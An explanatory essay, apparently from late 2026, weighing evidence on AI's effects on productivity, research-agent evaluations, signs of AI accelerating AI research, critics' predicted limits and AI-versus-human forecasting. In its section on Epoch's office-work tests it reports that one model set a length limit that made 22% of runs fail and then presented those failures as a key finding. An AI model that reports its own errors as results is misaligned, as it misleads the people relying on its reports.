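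The same release gives a much higher figure for the third quarter alone, a rise of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. This is an annualised rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, which it rarely does. The rate for the second quarter was 2.1%, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, cautions that the quarterly figures are volatile.

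Output per hour in the United States has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to roughly its long-run average after a slow period. ChatGPT appeared three years into the faster period, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. Productivity in manufacturing, where people use generative AI less than in offices, has hardly improved.

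In the surveys, workers say that AI saves 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6% in the second half of 2024. If they spent all the saved time producing more, AI would have added roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. That is a respectable share of the 2.4% growth, but it is about as large as the revision that the Bureau made to the annual figure within a few weeks, so a real effect of this size could be undetectable in the statistics.

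Taken at face value, the same answers suggest that Acemoglu's forecast is too low. He expected AI to save about 1.2% of the economy's labour after ten years, which he multiplied by labour's share of costs to get a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity. Workers already report savings of 2.2%, which would mean a gain of about 1.2% by the same formula. The increase in savings since 2024 would account for 0.3%, about half of his ten-year total in less than two years. But workers may overestimate the savings, as the developers in METR's study did, or use the saved time to rest, as Suh and Oh found in Korea. If either is true of half the reported time, the gain falls to roughly what he forecast.

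Comparing industries avoids the problem of self-reported savings. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They found no clear link between AI use and employment. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries such as software and finance adopt most new technologies early, and their productivity might have grown faster even without AI.

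### Building AI and using it

Some of the recent growth in the American economy comes from building AI rather than using it. Gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, driven by the construction of AI systems and purchases of software.

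GDP includes a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not the computers inside later prove useful. This investment is evidence that companies expect AI to be profitable, but very weak evidence that it is.

AI investment also adds less to GDP than the amounts spent. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that goes on foreign equipment, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $3 billion. The economist James Hamilton made this point about the third quarter in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), calling AI investment "gangbuster" but its net contribution "more modest".

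Building data centres also adds to growth only while the spending keeps increasing. If a country spends $400 billion on them one year and $500 billion the next, demand rises by $100 billion. If it spends $500 billion again in the third year, the building adds nothing to growth, and if spending then falls, it subtracts from growth. Gains from using AI persist. A firm that has learned to do its accounts in half the time, for example, keeps saving that time every year.

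Labor productivity, or output per hour, rises when workers have more equipment, even if they don't use it any better. Total factor productivity removes this effect by counting capital as an input. That makes it the better test of whether AI is useful, but it is available later and depends on more assumptions. Neither measure includes much of the benefit of using free chatbots at home, because GDP mostly counts things that people pay for.

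### Figures that would favour one view

Productivity growth of 2.4% is about what one would expect in 2026 whether Narayanan and Kapoor or the AI Futures Project are right. People have adopted AI quickly, but they use it for a small part of the day and few firms have reorganised around it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The AI Futures Project expects the large effects to begin after AI has taken over AI research, and expects the tasks that only people can do to keep growth near its usual rate until then. The earlier example of gradual automation had a similarly long period of ordinary growth. Today's ordinary statistics, or a single good quarter, are therefore very weak evidence for or against transformative AI.

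The surveys of use would also miss work that AI did alone, because they ask workers about their own jobs. The share of work hours in which AI assists has risen by a little over one percentage point a year. At that rate, it would take more than thirty years to reach half of all hours, which seems to support the normal technology view. But an AI agent that did a job with no worker involved would not add to the assisted hours, so the share could stay low even during the change that the AI Futures Project predicts.

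Some figures would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take decades to change the economy. If American output per hour grew by more than 5% a year for three or four years outside the industries that build data centres and chips, AI would be changing the economy faster than any earlier general-purpose technology did. That rate is over twice the average since 1947. Nearly as strong evidence would be a broad fall in the employment of experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI while their industries produced more, or a steep and lasting fall in the share of income that goes to workers. That share fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but a record low in one quarter of unusually fast growth is still weak evidence.

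The opposing view is harder to refute with economic statistics, because it allows for a long period with little visible economic effect. It would look wrong if national productivity were still growing by about 2% a year five years after AI companies had handed nearly all of their research to AI. That would mean bottlenecks outside the laboratory are as hard to remove as Narayanan and Kapoor say. A slowdown in AI progress would also count against the AI Futures Project's view, but tests of AI systems would show it long before national statistics did.

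Acemoglu's forecast is the easiest to refute, because a lasting gain of one percentage point a year in total factor productivity, concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, would disprove it within a few years. It is also the hardest to confirm, because the effect he predicts is too small to show up in the statistics.

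## Tests of AI on open-ended work and AI research

Most of the obstacles described so far lie outside the companies that build AI. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, so recursive self-improvement could begin while the rest of the economy was still learning to use earlier models. Slow diffusion would hold it back only if the research needed experience that companies can get only from customers. Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that people should take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously, but that he was "not particularly losing sleep over it".

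The two camps therefore disagree most about whether AI can do AI research. Part of that research consists of verifiable tasks, such as making a model train faster, where a computer can score every attempt. AI agents have already beaten human experts at several of these. The rest is open-ended and requires choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it, and noticing when an approach has failed.

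### Two unpublished papers

Researchers usually test AI on research in one of two ways. They give an agent a score to improve, which leaves out the open-ended part, or they submit AI-written papers to a conference and see whether reviewers accept them. Acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

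In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, introduced a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers. In one, a group that included the UK AI Security Institute asked whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each by changing the model's internal weights. In the other, a team led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto studied models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models become less accurate without warning when new data stop resembling the old. The task was to design an alarm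 that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, rented processors for experiments and full use of the web. It could start other agents to help it and get comments on its drafts from several AI reviewers. The team intervened three times, to fix a software fault, to add a day to the original five-day deadline, and to ask for more readable writing. The authors then graded the papers as if for a conference:

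| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both graders thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. The agents were mostly honest and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

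From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

1. The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. The alarm agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example".
2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the reasons the human graders later gave, and the agents answered by adding caveats and claiming less.
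3. They did not start again when an approach failed. The alarm agent had given up all its original ideas within fourteen hours, and spent the remaining days refining a negative result.
4. They managed time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent.
5. They lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

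Because the software that manages a model's memory and tools can cause failures, the team repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. This agent made the opposite mistake with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found real data, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small to settle much and ended with a negative result.

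### How far the result reaches

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the test, twelve collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that had been the true chance for each paper, both would still have failed about half the time. The finding depends more on how badly the papers failed, and on the same faults appearing in every run, than on the number of failures.

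The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. This probably made little difference, because AI reviewers, which had no answer of their own to defend, raised many of the same objections. That check is imperfect, since a reviewer that rejects everything looks perceptive when all the papers are bad. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon produce runaway superintelligence, and they released the reviews so that others can judge.

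I would expect many readers to ask how a person would have done.

The original authors had months, so the test does not show what a good researcher could have done in six days. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress in AI depends on this kind of research. A company might make a lot of progress by having agents improve one measurable quantity after another.

### Office work and freelance projects

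Epoch AI, the group behind the GATE simulation, tested leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

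That does not mean AI could do 65% of the job, because somebody still has to find and fix the faults, and the models may have earned the easier marks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement.

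In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, none of which met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks and OpenAI's did not change. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The staff of one small research organisation set the standard and marked the work, so the scores are a rougher guide to office work elsewhere.

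Results on a wider range of paid work depend heavily on the design of the test. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them, or six projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. In OpenAI's GDPval, published at about the same time in autumn 2025, professionals compared models' work with human experts' and rated the best model's work at least as good in nearly half of the comparisons. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects were whole jobs. Companies have since replaced the models behind both results several times, so neither figure describes current AI.

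SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a newer test called GDPx in November. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, chip design and recursive self-improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. They also say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their choice of fields suits people who track the best models but would exaggerate what AI does for an average job. The ranking also depends on the test, since GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch's results.

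### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

An agent that can't complete a research project alone may still help people finish theirs sooner. METR spent several months investigating this at Anthropic and published its report in early November. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

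Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be the plausible cause. The company has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company already has. She works at METR but had no part in the report. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

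Gains in research speed matter much more if they compound. Suppose the pace of research doubles each time AI improves by a certain amount, and the first such improvement takes a year. The next then takes six months and the one after that takes three, so any number of them would take less than two years in total. A single gain from one unusually good model would instead leave research at a faster but steady pace.

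The published data don't show which of these is happening. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that it also fits a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. Anthropic let METR publish very little of the underlying data, so outsiders can't check much more than the shape of the graph.

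OpenAI has released the most dramatic figures. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of pieces in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Put another way, the typical probability that a model gives to the right continuation used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

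gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of normal human research into its models at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Any improvement after so little change would look steep. Mowshowitz also reports concerns that the sample of code is small and that a change in how the models divide up text may have distorted the curve.

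*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, which gives outsiders a second company to compare. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Outsiders also cannot tell from loss figures whether people or AI did the research that lowered the loss.

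### The shortened forecasts

Mowshowitz writes that METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect recursive self-improvement sooner. He puts progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and says that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

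Forecasts based on METR's estimate do not independently confirm it. Anyone who doubts that the acceleration will compound has the same reason to doubt the dates in those forecasts.

AI companies could also choose to slow down, creating institutional friction where they now face little. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures to support a proposal that companies agree on limits and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan says companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

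### Whether judgement is catching up

Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The gap could grow even while AI improves quickly at both, if it improves faster at verifiable ones. For recursive self-improvement, the size of the gap matters less than whether AI becomes good enough at the open-ended part of AI research.

AI shows signs of improving. An Epoch researcher who tried to automate his own job in February found that AI failed every task. By October the best models were scoring 65% on Epoch's expanded set of tasks, and the group had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. But the same faults recur. In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan reported that an agent running on GPT-5 improved on the existing method in only one of fifteen attempts.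 They blamed, among other things, impatience, poor use of time and resources, and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. Opus 4.8 showed much the same faults in the summer, and the models Epoch tested in November showed some of them.

Training methods probably explain much of the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and open-ended tasks, unlike verifiable ones, don't provide one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies began using more reinforcement learning. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused on in training.

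Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing score, because their AI reviewers noticed faults that the agents could not repair. But the reviewers saw only bad papers, so the study could not show whether they would recognise a good one. The Epoch results give some reason to doubt it, because models there preferred their own output to better human work. Training against such a reviewer could produce papers that it rates highly but other readers do not.

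Agents already do better in fields where some of the work can be checked mathematically. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimization theory and physical science, and told them to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that review became the bottleneck, and the researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs. Some of these results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed the alarm task. But most of the output looked incremental, and nobody has established how much of it is new or useful.

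How much such bottlenecks matter depends on how much work they cover. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan's commentary on the shadow evaluations, invokes Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Kapoor and Narayanan write that even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts suited to AI would bring only a small overall gain if many bottlenecks remained. With s at 100, research would go only about twice as fast if p were 50%, but almost five times as fast if p were 80% and about seventeen times as fast if p were 95%. If METR is right that AI caused most of a doubling at Anthropic, p is already at least a third.

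Kapoor and Narayanan also expect obstacles that nobody has noticed yet because other obstacles limit progress first. For example, few people worried about electricity for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. Computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments could become such obstacles.

### Tests that suit their makers

Each side tends to use tests that favor its view. Narayanan and Kapoor's group tests whether an agent can complete a whole project to a high standard, and so far agents have not. People who expect rapid change more often measure how fast some ability is improving, and they usually find very fast growth. Both results can be accurate, because agents can improve quickly and still fall short of that standard.

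Tests of whole projects can also hide early progress. Suppose a publishable paper requires ten sound judgements in a row. An agent that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds with 11% of its papers, and one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds with 60%. The first agent would probably fail both papers in a two-paper test, so later improvement could seem sudden. Trends in single skills can overstate progress, because fast improvement in nine of the ten judgements helps little if the tenth stays poor.

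### How long a result lasts

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, whereas a measured ability lasts, because later models add to it. The shadow evaluations fit this argument well. The finding that agents can do the engineering of AI research still holds, but the scores of 2 and 1 are for Opus 4.8. By the autumn even GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model in the rerun, trailed GPT-6 Astra by 162 to 166 on Epoch's index, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so four points is three or four months of progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

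Impatience and weak judgement have appeared in models from GPT-5 to those of November 2026, so these faults are not specific to one system. Findings about them therefore stay relevant for longer than any single score, though the faults may be becoming less severe. Repeating the same open-ended test on each new model would show whether they are.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure. A shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time for each paper and needs a supply of good unpublished research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluation with newer models, including Fable 5, but Anthropic deliberately limited what that model can do in frontier AI research, and the researchers were still seeking fuller access when they published.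 The models that companies use internally are the most likely to start recursive self-improvement, and outsiders usually get to test them last.

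## Predicted limits on AI ability and how they have fared

The impatience and weak judgement of today's research agents may disappear in later models. Some critics predict more lasting limits, because they think language models lack something that further improvement of the same kind cannot supply. If they are right, there will still be a lot of work that AI cannot do, however well firms reorganise.

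### Bender, LeCun and Marcus on language models

Bender describes a language model as a model of which word forms tend to occur together in text. Its makers use it to produce one likely word after another, and she thinks testers misread this process when they conclude that a model can reason. In her view, a high score on a finite set of questions does not establish an ability unless somebody can explain how the system gets the answers right. She cites ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, to show how little fluent conversation proves. ELIZA turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase.

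In 2022 Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who quotes them in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, gives the reason: people learn by acting on the world, with bodies and aims of their own, while a language model passively predicts the next piece of text.

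Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. He doubts the current approach to building a thinking machine but has no objection to one in principle, since he considers the brain "a biological computer". Bender, who often sides with him in public, disagrees with him about the mind. She quotes the phrase and treats it as another passing metaphor, like Descartes's comparison of the nerves to hydraulic machinery.

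Mitchell's essay describes some evidence that AI models generalise poorly. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did much worse when such details were added. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and expects no easy fix. Yet he has argued that a network can't become good at predicting text without learning about the world the text describes.

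### Which claims a test can settle

Only some of these claims imply that AI will fail at a specific task. LeCun made one such claim in a podcast interview in January 2022. He thought that no text explained that an object lying on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, however large the model. Within about a year and a half, chatbots trained mostly on text were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

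In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, Marcus listed five things he did not expect AI to do by 2029: follow what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary instructions, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He was willing to concede if AI managed three of them.

| Claim | Can a test settle it? | Position in late 2026 |
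|---|---|---|
| LeCun: a text-trained model will never learn that objects move with a table | Yes | Failed |
| Marcus: AI will manage at most two of the five tasks by 2029 | Yes, in 2029 | Open |
| Mitchell and Sutskever: models generalise worse than people | Yes, for one kind of work at a time | Weakened in mathematics, stands for open-ended work |
| LeCun and Browning: language alone will never be enough | Hardly, because companies now train models on much else | Untested |
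| Bender: models only process word forms | No | Unaffected |

Results in mathematics count against the prediction that models would stay close to their training data. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of hard math problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

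Benchmark scores can mislead if a model has seen the answers. Mitchell points out that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before its training data ended, in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof, found while working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, adds that the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that people working without AI released a separate proof of that version the same day. The mathematician and Claude could not have copied their proof from existing text, but because they worked together, the result does not establish what the model could have done by itself.

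The speed of this surprised professional forecasters too. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. One surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander adds that such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

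Others can check a mathematical proof, so success at proofs is compatible with the failures on open-ended research described earlier. That success does refute the broad version of the claim, that models can only recombine what people have already written.

The argument about bodies has also become easier to test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and in November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. A model without a body can evidently learn enough about movement to control a simulated one. But 39 failures in 100 attempts would be far too many in a real kitchen, and cooking is probably the item on Marcus's list that AI is furthest from managing.

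None of these results refutes LeCun and Browning's 2022 claim about models trained on language alone, because companies also train the leading models on images, people's ratings of their answers and problems with checkable solutions. For the same reason, the claim puts no limit on the systems companies actually build.

Bender's claim is even harder to refute, since she could describe any proof as a likely sequence of word forms. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to economic effects. A firm that hands its accounts to an AI system needs them to be right, whether or not the system understands bookkeeping. A lack of understanding would matter if it caused errors that testing could not anticipate. This is close to what Mitchell fears, and experiments can investigate it.

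### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea of superintelligence, which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They do not say that language models lack some essential faculty. They argue that intelligence is not well defined across species and can't be measured on one scale, contrary to the common picture of a line with mice, chimpanzees and humans on it and a machine far beyond them all. They would ask instead about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have greatly increased by using technology.

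The AI Futures Project replies with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a half-serious paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that applies the usual arguments against superintelligence to size and concludes that no machine can be larger than a person. One of those arguments is that intelligence isn't one-dimensional, but neither is size. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a hot-air balloon seems to have negative weight. A person standing on a train is arguably larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

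The parody succeeds against the argument from definitions. A concept can be vague in the middle and clear at the extremes. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person because it exceeds a person in length, width, height and weight, and a system that did everything far better than any person would be superintelligent on any reasonable definition. Present AI is more like the snake, which exceeds a person in only some dimensions, because it can solve important open problems in mathematics but fails at parts of ordinary office work. The parody does not show that anyone will build a superintelligent system.

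Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about power is also still correct, because a person who uses a powerful tool does become more powerful. The example of the person on the train is a joke about size rather than power. Whether people with AI can keep up with AI acting alone is a factual question that a definition can't answer.

### Why forecasting might have a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor then make a prediction that does not depend on defining intelligence. They accept that computers play chess far better than people, but think few real tasks are like chess. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains because the outcome is partly random, and they think trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical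 events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The final score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

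Suppose that in each of a thousand elections the favourite has an 80% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster answers 80% every time, which scores 0.04 when the favourite wins and 0.64 when it loses. The average is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

A less skilled forecaster who always answers 70% has an average error score of 0.17. The perfect forecaster does only 0.01 better, because the remaining 0.16 is irreducible. If geopolitics is like this, even a superintelligent system would barely beat a good human.

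But how much error is irreducible depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose a forecaster who read all the local newspapers would discover that the favourite's chance is 95% in half of these elections and 65% in the other half. That forecaster would average about 0.14. This gain of 0.02 is larger than the lead that the best human forecasters recently had over AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* puts at 0.017, or about a year of AI progress. After an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, a model from October 2024 scored 0.117 and one from October 2025 scored 0.102.

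The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think that humans have reached the limit. People differ enormously in skill, so the best forecaster in a city will usually beat the best in a village. Methods also improve. In 1980, an observer might have thought that professional pundits were as accurate as forecasters could be. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually accurate records, and later the website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Evolution did not select people for low Brier scores, a measure of forecasting error, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the lowest possible score.

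This is a good argument that nobody knows where the limit is, but it doesn't establish that AI can improve much before reaching it. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may be little room left for improvement in forecasting.

### AI against expert forecasters

Claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters began before the evidence was strong. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed eleven such analyses and judged none of the results conclusive. In one, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities afterwards to correct a systematic bias, and had not adjusted the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the AI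 scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The questions had also resolved before the test, so articles the system retrieved may have given away some answers.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids this problem by asking about the future. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data could not rule out equal accuracy. The human predictions also dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on the new questions.

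Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It said the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though teams that discuss and update do better. It also found that few of the questions were about geopolitics, and one was about whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Many systems could also see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. One older model was barely forecasting, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

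Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether anyone had improved on those prices. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens the claim for AI, but the benchmark also gives no clear evidence of human skill beyond the market's.

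The best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wording comes from Metaculus, because it uses live questions and compares teams. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the ten best AI systems, or bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each team's answers, mostly by taking the median, and scores one team against the other, with zero meaning they did equally well.

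| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals were far ahead of the bots when Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, but a year later the gap had almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference, so it could easily be chance. That figure implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the tournament could have missed a modest lead for either side. Individual professionals are still a little stronger than individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from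 nine in the spring.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with about fifty questions. A bot came third in the spring, and another was leading the summer contest on 20 August. Two days later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the result, but he is also a skilled forecaster.

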